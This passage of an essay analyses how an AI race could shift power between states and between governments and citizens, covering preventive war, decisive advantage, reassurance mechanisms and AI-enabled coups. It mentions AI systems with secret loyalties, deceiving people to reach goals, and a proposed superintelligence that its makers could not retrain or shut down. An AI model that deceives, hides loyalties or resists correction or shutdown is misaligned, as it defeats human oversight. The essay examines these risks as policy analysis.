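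Fearon's argument would greatly weaken the case for preventive war. Suppose nuclear weapons guarantee a declining state half of the disputed prize in every later period. Its future is then worth 5 however low *q* falls, and the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, more than it can get by fighting. The guarantee covers only what a state would plausibly use nuclear weapons to defend. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help an attacker take marginal territory, or land from a country without nuclear weapons. He also thinks a leader who wrongly believed a first strike could work might be dangerous in an intense crisis.

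In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the most recent of these assessments, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers for a country that races: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They doubt that preventive war is likely, partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and partly because both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless. But the United States ran that risk in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall et al. think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

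Their argument about disbelief is already becoming somewhat weaker. The American analyst Jacob Stokes has proposed that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China were about to reach AGI first. Data centres have also become targets in ordinary war. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither example shows that a government would attack a nuclear power's AI programme, and Iran attacked two smaller states that were not competing for AGI.

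Rendall et al. identify a similar danger for Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis over the island into a war. Taiwan would then be in much the same position as Fazal's buffer states. Its chip industry may deter an attack that would destroy it, but it also gives each side a stronger reason to fear the other controlling the island.

AI can also worsen Fearon's other cause of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but can't reliably measure what an AI system can do. Two states could look at the same evidence and both expect to win. Rendall and colleagues also report a more hopeful view that AGI might help states monitor arms agreements or bind themselves to promises, which would directly address the commitment problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*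 (Root, 2026) presents a game model in which players can cooperate once they share dangers such as misuse or loss of control. A shared danger gives them a reason to want an agreement, but they would still need a way to check that both were keeping it.

### Shifts that take months

Past power transitions took decades. Germany needed about forty years after its unification to match British output, and Organski and Kugler's twenty-year periods were short enough to capture this, but their tests could not detect a gap that opened and closed within one year. Most measures of national power are also annual, and output would be a poor guide to an advantage that came from software.

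A few sudden shifts in power are on record. The United States acquired a nuclear monopoly in 1945 and did not fight to keep it, though it had only about fifty bombs as late as 1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union lost its allies and then broke up between 1989 and 1991 without attacking anyone to prevent it, but its leaders still had thousands of nuclear weapons and mostly did not expect an invasion. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate on nearly the scale that China or the United States could. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied attacks on nuclear programmes, including those that governments seriously considered and rejected, and found that states turned to them mainly when they felt highly threatened by the target country.

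These cases differ too much from one another, and from an AI race, to give a probability. They all concern a weapon or a collapse that outsiders could recognise, whereas the value of a new AI system may be unclear even to its makers. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, concludes that this uncertainty could prompt some leaders to attack because they feared the worst and others to hold back because the danger seemed vague and distant.

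The speed of a shift in power matters mainly relative to the time governments need to bargain. The model's "period" is the time it takes to agree on new terms and carry them out. American and Soviet negotiators took two and a half years to reach their first agreement to limit missiles, signed in 1972. An advantage from AI that grew over ten years would leave time for several such agreements, and Powell's small steps would apply, but one that grew over six months would be complete before negotiators working at that pace could reach a single agreement, so the whole change would count as one step.

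Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, similarly argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. Both arguments are plausible for weapons that need new production lines, but they are less reassuring about cyberattacks, which a state could launch almost as soon as it had the software.

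A very fast shift in power might also pass without a preventive war because nobody notices it in time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month.

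## What happens among states if AI puts one far ahead

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. A lead in AI might close as quickly, or it might widen until no rival could catch up. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the second outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning advantages large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that the leader must be able to keep its position indefinitely. By that standard, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage in 1946.

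### Whether AI could produce a decisive advantage

One state could pull far ahead through economic growth. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but AI that automated research and production might make growth accelerate. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly one year later. If output doubles every ten years, the leader's economy is about 7 per cent larger. If output doubles every year, the leader's is twice as large, and if it doubles every month, about 4,000 times as large. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, concludes that the leading country could end up producing over 99 per cent of the world's output, though only if it tried hard to. No economy has come close to doubling every year. China took about seven years to double its output in its fastest decades, and new factories cannot open until they have ore, power lines and machine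 tools.

Spying could keep a lagging state close to the leader, as it did for the Soviet Union, whose first atomic bomb largely copied an American design. A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argued that spying would become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. But an AI system is a set of files, and a thief who copied them would get the system that does the research as well as its results.

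The other route is military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. The main obstacle is a rival's ability to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could remove this obstacle by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos before they fired, and intercept whatever survived. He argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented this. If AI did most of the design and paperwork, a leading state could afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

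Pimpale's figures only partly support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold saving, but he predicts only about a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. He also examines two rocket companies, where research and office work make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing, where he expects cheaper components, and from cutting the extra paperwork that defence contracts require.

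Submarines may be a weaker point than missiles. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a hypothetical in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the science would be decades ahead of what the designers of America's newest missile submarines planned for. Submarines take so long to build that even a smaller acceleration could matter.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that a disarming strike could succeed and lists several countermeasures. Even a state without AGI could keep its launch systems off computer networks, print its codes on paper, hide warheads on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. A cyberattack on a rival's communications would wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves. New weapons also need factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions, which gives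 other states time to respond. Fearon's best example is North Korea, which has fewer than half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its wealth, has not been able to change that.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. According to its summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, they think even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the attacker open to unacceptable damage. If 5 per cent of China's more than 600 warheads survived, it would still have at least 30. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them, also reports that they conceded very fast progress in AI could open dangerous gaps before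 rivals had time to adapt.

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument when the rival is a large nuclear power that notices the danger in time. But most states have no nuclear weapons, and many of them rely on the American arsenal, which could not protect them if the United States were the state ahead.

### How a leader might reassure its rivals

A rival might start a preventive war before anyone knew whether a decisive advantage was possible. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would never "trample" them, that is, use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

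They identify two problems. In the power-shift problem, a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer and stronger. In the type-shift problem, the government that makes a promise may not be the one that has to keep it, or its aims may change as it becomes able to dominate others.

A state can make a promise more believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest go through four kinds.

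| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Voters may forgive a broken promise to an adversary, and other states may no longer be able to punish it |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Research to make AI systems respect other states' sovereignty | An aggressive state will pay it too |
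| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | An aggressive state will pay it too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | The assets must be worth more than domination |

Their model shows why the first and last kinds are more useful. If domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader, a penalty of 60 for breaking the promise will not stop it, but a penalty of 100 will. A loss that the leader bears whether or not it breaks the promise does not help, because an aggressive leader has the most to gain from avoiding war until its advantage is complete.

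Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. A dominant United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike both the host and the victim of the broken promise at the same moment.

Rivals are easier to reassure when they are unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival rates the harm from war now at 20 and the harm from American abuse of such an advantage at 100. It will wait rather than fight if it puts the chance of suffering that abuse at 20 per cent or less. If it is sure the United States will gain the advantage, it must think Washington is no more than 20 per cent likely to abuse it. But suppose it sees only an even chance that such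 an advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would be the one to get it. The United States then has a one in four chance of gaining the advantage, so the rival will wait even if it thinks Washington would be 80 per cent likely to abuse it. A rival that expects to catch up eventually also needs American restraint to last only until then.

This argument seems right for the present, when nobody can be sure what AI will make possible. It weakens as the lead becomes more obvious. The rival would see itself in greater danger, and the United States would need to offer stronger guarantees just as it had less to fear from refusing them.

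Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of domination. American AI systems might lack the most dangerous capabilities, or refuse to use them against other countries no matter who gave the order. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check every system they knew about and rule out secret ones. An AI that refused to design a weapon might still make discoveries that people could use to build one. It would also have to pass its refusal on to every successor it helped build, which could make errors in its goals very hard to correct.

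More modest measures are available now. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, write that respect into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, and give Congress more control over a first strike. Patell and Guest think each measure would be weak alone, but several together might reassure an uncertain rival.

Their proposal would do less for small states. It is meant to avoid a preventive war, which Denmark or Tuvalu could not start, so Washington would have little reason to include them. It also protects states' survival but not their autonomy. The leading state could keep its promise never to trample anyone and still decide which companies its neighbours could trade with.

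### Resilience and rules built into chips

Because Mazarr expects gradual progress, he proposes an alternative to threats of sabotage, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would show restraint in using new capabilities. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to damage. This resilience would include dispersing data centres, protecting power and water systems, and keeping the ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience.

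Much of Mazarr's plan avoids the problem of making promises that other countries will believe, because a country can protect its own data centres without trusting anyone. But the plan works mainly by keeping the two great powers roughly level. If one pulled far ahead anyway, the other would be left with its defences and its ability to retaliate. Most countries cannot keep up with the United States or China.

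*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching to each AI chip a processor that could prove how the chip had been used or block certain uses. States could use these processors in two ways. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any country from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the size of training runs or letting each bloc disable much of the others' computing power. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader advance but bar it from building technology that threatened other states' survival.

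Leading states would prefer the sovereignty guarantee because it requires less of them. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states may do better to demand the other guarantee early. If lagging states accept a ban on foreseeable dangerous weapons, they may be far too weak to object when an unforeseen weapon appears.

The processor could also enforce rules that change only when all or most of the participating states sign an update. This would partly solve the type-shift problem, because a new government could not simply cancel its predecessor's promise. The new government could still start making ordinary chips, but that would take time and others might notice. Factories would also need close supervision. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Patell and Guest cite an estimate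 that the technology may take several years to develop.

### What middle powers can bargain with

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the machines that print their finest patterns, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korean firms supply much of their memory. Other countries can offer land and electricity. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi planned to use 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce.

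In 2026 Forethought advised democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use assets like these to secure access to the best AI models on the same terms as American companies. They could also buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy. If Washington refused them access, they should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. This form of hedging depends on China remaining a serious competitor.

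The threat would be hard to carry out. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping their supply. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. Like any coalition, the middle powers would also face a collective-action problem.

The allies' leverage may not last. An embargo would not switch off chips already delivered, and a country with superintelligence might learn to make the equipment itself. Forethought therefore suggests giving allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. It also proposes that allies demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush them. That refusal would be binding only if the United States could not retrain, replace or shut down the system. Forethought acknowledges that this would mean permanently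 handing political and military power to AI, which might seem insane to Americans.

Electricity and sites may keep their value longer than chip-making equipment, because even a superintelligence needs power. But data centres abroad are useful to their owner only while the host country is safe and friendly, and they can attract attacks, as Amazon's did in the Emirates.

### The old protections against a lasting lead

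A decisive advantage would change the restraint condition in two ways. Seizing a weak state would become easier, and the leader could expect to keep its gains, so it would give the future more weight. Multiplying both sides of the earlier condition by 1−*d* gives an equivalent version:

*g* ≥ (1−*d*)*t* + *dv*

As *d* approaches 1, the one-time gain or loss *t* hardly matters, and the leader mostly compares *g* with *v*. The table gives the right-hand side for an ordinary strong state (*d* = 0.9) and for one that expects its lead to last (*d* = 0.99). It assumes *g* = 3, *t* = 10 and *v* = 3.2 except where a row lists different values.

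| Protection | Assumed effect | Ordinary strong state | State with a lasting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.88: seizure | 3.27: seizure |
| An ally or army that fights one costly war | *t* falls to −10 | 1.88: restraint | 3.07: seizure |
| Lasting boycott or refusal to work | *v* falls to 2.7 | 3.43: seizure | 2.77: restraint |
| Better terms from the weak state | *g* rises to 3.3 | 3.88: seizure | 3.27: restraint |
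| One-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation costing 1,000 | *t* falls to −90 | −6.12: restraint | 2.27: restraint |

The rule against conquest works largely by threatening lasting losses, which would still matter to a state far ahead of the others. But a leading state that produced most of the world's output would lose little if other countries refused to trade with it. The rule would then depend on that state's own belief in it, as Wendt thought American restraint towards the Bahamas did. Great wealth might make it easier to act on that belief, because taking a small country would add so little to the leading state's income that it would hardly be worth the shame.

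Other states would have to balance against the leader before its lead became decisive, by withholding chips or insisting on shared access to AI. Once the leader was stronger than all of them combined, a coalition could at most inflict a one-time loss, which a patient leader might accept. Nuclear retaliation is the exception, because a weaker state can inflict an enormous loss without matching the leader's strength.

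Hierarchy could survive longer, since a leader can collect what it wants from an obedient government for as long as the relationship lasts. But if AI also made direct rule easy, *v* would rise, and an obedient state could be annexed, as Awadh was. Ikenberry's strategic restraint would have little appeal for a leader that expected no decline.

Hedging requires a second power strong enough to turn to, and neutrality has value only while other states can still fight each other, so a small state would have to accommodate the leader. It could offer a good location, minerals or electricity for as long as the leader wanted them, but it could not resist if the leader demanded better terms.

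Resistance would matter mainly where the leading state still needed people's work or consent. A small state that had no nuclear weapons, and whose people had nothing the leader wanted, would have little protection if the leader wanted its land.

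## What the evidence on weak states says about citizens without leverage

In Hobbes's account, people escape the danger they pose to one another by submitting to a ruler stronger than any of them. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke mocked this as guarding against polecats and foxes and then thinking it safe to be devoured by lions. A citizen today could no more defeat the police than Tuvalu could defeat the United States, yet most governments leave most of their citizens alone most of the time. Unequal vulnerability is already normal inside states, and AI would increase the inequality.

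The stronger side could be a government, a company that owned the best AI systems, or a faction of ministers or officers who controlled them. The restraint condition applies in each case. The record of weak states helps to predict when it will hold, but only where citizens have something to rely on similar to what those states had.

### What states have that citizens lack

| Protection | What a weak state has | What a citizen has |
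|---|---|---|
| Territory and organised force | Borders, police and usually an army | A home that officials can enter, and no force except as part of a group |
| Rival patrons | Other great powers | Opposition parties, courts, other employers, foreign governments |
| Recognised standing | Recognition by many governments | Citizenship and rights that the citizen's own state enforces |
| Exit | It can change allies but cannot move | Emigration, if another country will admit them |
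| Costly resistance | War, guerrilla war, boycott | Strikes, unpaid taxes, protest, revolt |
| Usefulness to the strong | Bases, minerals, trade | Taxes, work, military service |

The largest difference is that a citizen's standing comes from the state he or she may need protection from, whereas a small state's standing comes from other governments, so its strongest neighbour cannot cancel it. In 1976 South Africa's apartheid government began declaring some of its Black "homelands" independent and taking South African citizenship from the people it assigned to them. Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, point out that these homelands were as much states in practice as some other African territories, but no government except South Africa recognised them. Other governments could withhold recognition, but they could not make Pretoria treat these people as citizens.

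Unlike states, citizens can move. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its government built the Berlin Wall because the economy could not keep losing people. But leaving puts pressure on a ruler only if he wants people to stay. Azerbaijan lost nothing it needed when the Armenians left Nagorno-Karabakh. Emigrants must also find a country that will take them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays, that countries admit immigrants mainly because their work is valuable. If machines did that work, fewer countries would open their borders.

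Citizens resist mostly by refusing to cooperate. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones, partly because large peaceful crowds persuaded soldiers and officials to stop obeying. Chenoweth later reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s, so this form of resistance was becoming less effective before AI could have had much to do with it.

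### Why rulers share power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), a standard account of citizens' leverage, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a rich elite ruling a poorer majority that can threaten revolt only occasionally, when a lost war or a depression brings people onto the streets. The elite can promise them better terms, but once the protests end it has no reason to keep that promise. It can solve this commitment problem by extending the vote, which gives citizens a say even when they can't threaten revolt. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who widened the franchise in 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

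Suppose that citizens and the elite each receive 50 a year and value each year at 0.9 of the one before. A successful revolt would leave the citizens with 60 a year, which is worth 600. They can threaten to revolt in one year out of five, on average. In such a year the elite can raise the citizens' income to 80 at most, because heavier taxes would wreck the economy. Even if the elite does this in every threatened year, the arrangement is worth only 584 to the citizens, so they revolt. If they get the vote and use it to secure 62 a year, that is worth 620, and they don't revolt.

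The elite keeps 38 a year under democracy, worth 380. It could keep 50 a year by crushing each threatened revolt, and it will do this if crushing one costs less than about 43. The next table assumes that repression costs more than that, and that citizens whose revolt fails go back to 50 a year.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Worth of revolting | Income the elite must offer in a threatened year | What the elite does |
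|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 85.7, more than it can pay | Extends the vote |
| 80% | 580 | 78.6 | Pays while the threat lasts |
| 50% | 550 | 67.9 | Pays less while the threat lasts |
| 0% | 500 | 50 | Offers nothing |

Armed machines and automated surveillance could reduce both the chance that a revolt succeeds and the cost of crushing it. If repression cost 10, it would be worth 472 to the elite, who would then refuse the vote even in the first row. An established democracy would also be at risk. If citizens could no longer revolt, taking back the vote would gain the elite 120, so a coup would be worthwhile at a cost of 50 but not at 150.

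Acemoglu and Robinson's account leaves out some of the ways people got the vote. Women in New Zealand won it in 1893 without threatening a revolution. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that newly rich groups often pushed for representation to protect their property from the state. But those groups had leverage too, because the state wanted to tax them.

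### How AI could end rulers' dependence on the ruled

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people control governments and economies both by voting and choosing what to buy, and by doing the work that governments and economies need to run. The second kind of control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, so people have had money to spend on what they want. If AI replaced most labour, people would no longer have that money unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

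Kulveit and his co-authors describe three ways a state depends on its people. The state needs their taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and let them prosper. It needs them as soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. It also needs them to write, interpret and apply the law, which they do using their own judgement. AI could weaken all three without anyone planning it, because a government that kept relying on people might fall behind its rivals.

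The obvious remedies may make citizens more dependent on the state. If AI took most jobs and the state paid everyone an income, citizens would lose their economic influence over the state and rely on it for money, which would give it economic influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden to the state, since people would then benefit from the economy only as long as the state served their interests.

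They compare this future with "rentier states", which live off oil or other resources and can neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. *The Intelligence Curse* relies on the same comparison, arguing that governments and companies invest in people who bring them taxes or profits, or who can remove them from power. A state that earned its revenue from AI would gain little from funding schools or unemployment pay. Drago and Laine think the best case would resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on a shared fund but few can change their position. In a worse case, the people who owned capital when AI replaced labour would become a hereditary aristocracy.

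Both arguments describe a slow loss of leverage, while Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concerns a sudden one. The report argues that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, but that a small group could seize power without them if AI systems did their work and obeyed only that group. It also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, and of officials or company leaders who keep the most capable systems to themselves. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and considers established democracies vulnerable too.

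South Korea shows how much can depend on the people who receive the orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed over fences to get in, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within about six hours of declaring it. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he had not done so. If the troops had been machines that obeyed the president, they might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

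Human forces are not a reliable check, though. Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. It is uncertain how much easier AI would make coups. Drago and Laine expect AI to reduce the number of people who must agree before an army acts, but they point out that software could restrict who may give which orders more firmly than custom does. Those restrictions could protect a constitution if its defenders wrote them, or a usurper if he did.

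### Whether people can keep power without being useful

The best reply to these arguments is that many people already have influence without economic leverage. Pensioners do little paid work, and no army conscripts them. Rich democracies nevertheless spend around 8 per cent of national output on public pensions, largely because older people vote. A population without jobs might use its votes in the same way. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs and who expect pensions themselves one day. Their influence is good evidence that votes are powerful in a working democracy, but it does not show that democracy would last if the state no longer needed its citizens.

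The evidence on oil states is also weaker than the comparison suggests. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries from the years before they produced oil and found little sign that oil made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep the profits. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether AI profits go straight to the state or to many private owners whom it must tax. Norway had a parliament for more than 150 years before it found much oil. Most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so even Norway doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people.

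*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts, including that of Kulveit et al., for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because AI development needs investors, electricity and courts that enforce contracts. If AI damaged the institutions that provide these, progress might stall and give people time to respond. But the damage could also cause a sudden collapse, which would be no safer for citizens.

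These replies give good reasons to doubt that people will lose power as soon as they lose their jobs, but they are less reassuring over decades. A government that did not need its citizens might respect them out of habit and law for a long time, but it would lose little by stopping.

### Borders that protect bad governments

The survival of weak states since 1945 does not necessarily mean that weak parties in general are safe, because the territorial integrity norm protects states, and a state's government may be the greatest danger to its people.

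Jackson and Rosberg separated two kinds of statehood. A state is empirical if its government really controls its territory, and juridical if other governments recognise it. In 1981 the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda did not have a monopoly of force within their own borders. Soldiers had carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries south of the Sahara since 1958. Yet no state in the region had disappeared or lost territory by force. (Eritrea and South Sudan have become independent since then, each after decades of war and a referendum.)

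Jackson and Rosberg compare the shared fear that led African governments to accept colonial borders with the insecurity that leads Hobbes's people to accept a ruler. The Organization of African Unity, founded in 1963, upheld a rule against interference. But only governments were part of that bargain. International society, they write, does not "protect individuals or private groups from their governments". They count the war in which Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin among the organization's few significant failures, although his regime had killed a very large number of Ugandans, perhaps 300,000.

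Other governments applied the rule the same way to Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians by January 1979, when a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power. The United Nations General Assembly condemned the invasion and let the Khmer Rouge, and later a coalition that included them, keep Cambodia's seat for about a decade.

Recognition also gives a government access to loans and aid. Jackson and Rosberg's main example is Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where foreign support helped keep a corrupt government in power. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled the country from 1965 to 1997. Lenders and donors could not make sure he spent their money properly without interfering in a sovereign state.

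The political scientist Boaz Atzili argues in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012) that fixed borders keep weak states weak. He says rulers who feared conquest had to build tax offices, schools and armies and win some loyalty to keep their countries, as Brandenburg-Prussia's rulers did after 1640. Congo and Lebanon faced no threat of conquest after 1945, stayed weak and fell into civil wars that drew in their neighbours. Atzili concludes in *The Virtues and Vices of Fixed Territorial Ownership* that fixed borders benefit regions of strong states but mostly harm regions of weak ones.

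*Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 5* (Van Evera, Kacowicz and colleagues, 2012) accepts parts of Atzili's argument that fixed borders contribute to state weakness. Arie Kacowicz doubted that they were a major cause. Hendrik Spruyt asked why groups in Lebanon and Congo had welcomed foreign armies as allies against domestic rivals instead of uniting against the invaders. Cameron Thies stressed bad leadership, including Mobutu's. Atzili's own case of Poland-Lithuania shows a danger of allowing conquest, since its nobles blocked reform until its neighbours partitioned the country. Atzili probably identifies a real effect, but a return to conquest would be hard to justify as a way of improving governments, and Prussia's strength did little for its serfs.

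Atzili and Kulveit and colleagues both draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of European states to war. Rulers who had to fight needed taxpayers and recruits, and had to give them something in return. If machines did the fighting and earned the revenue, a threatened ruler would buy more machines. Allowing conquest again would then endanger weak states without giving rulers a new reason to care for their people.

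### Dividing power inside a state

Citizens can also seek safety as weak states do when they rely on several great powers to check one another. In *The Federalist* in 1788, James Madison estimated that a country could maintain an army of no more than one in a hundred of its people, or 25,000 to 30,000 men in the United States. If the federal government used such an army against the people, the states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million, outnumbering it about seventeen to one. His calculation assumes that an army can grow only with the population, but a government with a fleet of armed drones would not face that limit.

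Daniel Deudney develops the wider idea in *Bounding Power* (2007), arguing that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains their ruler. His alternative is a system of mutual restraints, which he calls "negarchy". He thinks people need more restraint when they can more easily harm one another within a given space, so better weapons call for stronger restraints. His main historical example is the American union between 1787 and 1861, when the states kept their militias, the federal army was small, and separate branches of government could block one another.

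The American union is the most useful model for citizens facing AI, because it avoids both chaos and a ruler nobody can stop. But it protected only those who had a share of power. By 1860 Americans held nearly four million people in slavery, and the limits on federal power that protected the states also protected slaveholders from abolition. A slave in Georgia was in much the same position as a Ugandan under Amin, because a recognised border kept out anyone who might have helped. The arrangement then ended in a civil war that killed about 700,000 people.

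Foreign governments sometimes apply the pressure that citizens cannot. International banks stopped renewing South Africa's loans in 1985, and the American Congress imposed sanctions the next year over President Ronald Reagan's veto. These measures probably hastened the end of apartheid. But South Africa's mines and factories also depended on Black workers, and around 300,000 miners went on strike in 1987. It is hard to say how much the sanctions would have achieved against a government that did not need those workers.

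### Which protections citizens could keep

Balancing carries over best from weak states to citizens. Legislatures, courts, provinces and rival companies can check a ruler as long as each has some means of its own and none can command all the machines. To maintain this balance, Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that AI projects share their most capable systems with more than one body and test them for hidden loyalties. In the earlier example, measures like these keep the cost of a coup above 120.

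Soldiers and officials bring their own judgement and consciences to work. If machines replace them, designers would have to build in an equivalent deliberately, for instance by making the machines refuse to act against a legislature. Even if such refusals became reliable, someone would have to decide which orders are unlawful. Keeping people in command posts would be simpler but slower, and a government that feared its rivals might give it up.

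Citizens' income also needs protection from the government. If people owned shares in AI companies, a government would have to confiscate property to cut off their income, whereas it could stop a monthly payment with one decision. But courts have to defend those shares, so ownership helps only while power remains divided. Drago and Laine do not expect better institutions to be stable on their own, and they want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. They accept that spreading powerful technology could also arm criminals and give governments a reason to centralise control.

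Territory, distance and outside recognition help protect weak states but hardly protect citizens from their own rulers. A citizen has no hinterland to retreat into, and the rule against conquest protects the borders of whatever government rules him. Strikes, tax revolts and emigration would lose their force as rulers stopped needing workers, taxpayers and recruits. A ruler who wanted genuine loyalty or consent would still depend on people to give it, as an occupier depends on them when its aims require compliance, but many rulers have been satisfied as long as people did not speak out.

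In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, citizens gain lasting rights by demanding them while they can still threaten the elite. Most people's work is still valuable, so they have the leverage to demand control over how governments and companies use AI. If they wait until machines can replace them as workers and soldiers, they will have much less to bargain with.

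## What the evidence says about people facing AI actors stronger than they are

A ruler who replaced his workers and soldiers with machines would still need air, water and food, and would probably want his grandchildren to live somewhere pleasant. An AI actor, meaning an AI system or group of systems that pursues goals of its own, might have none of these needs or wishes. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and authoritarianism, treats a dictator who uses AI and an AI that becomes the dictator as versions of the old problem of unchecked power, but warns that confusing the two makes it hard to say what kind of governance would help.

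Small states have long lived beside great powers, so perhaps people could live beside AI actors far stronger than themselves. No such actor exists yet. Superintelligence "remains hypothetical", according to the legal paper *From Slaves to Synths* (2026). AI systems in late 2026 can write software and carry out long research tasks with little supervision, but they run on computers that companies own and can switch off. Some of the behaviour that worries people has already appeared on a small scale. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which AI systems deceived people when this helped them reach a goal.

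### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

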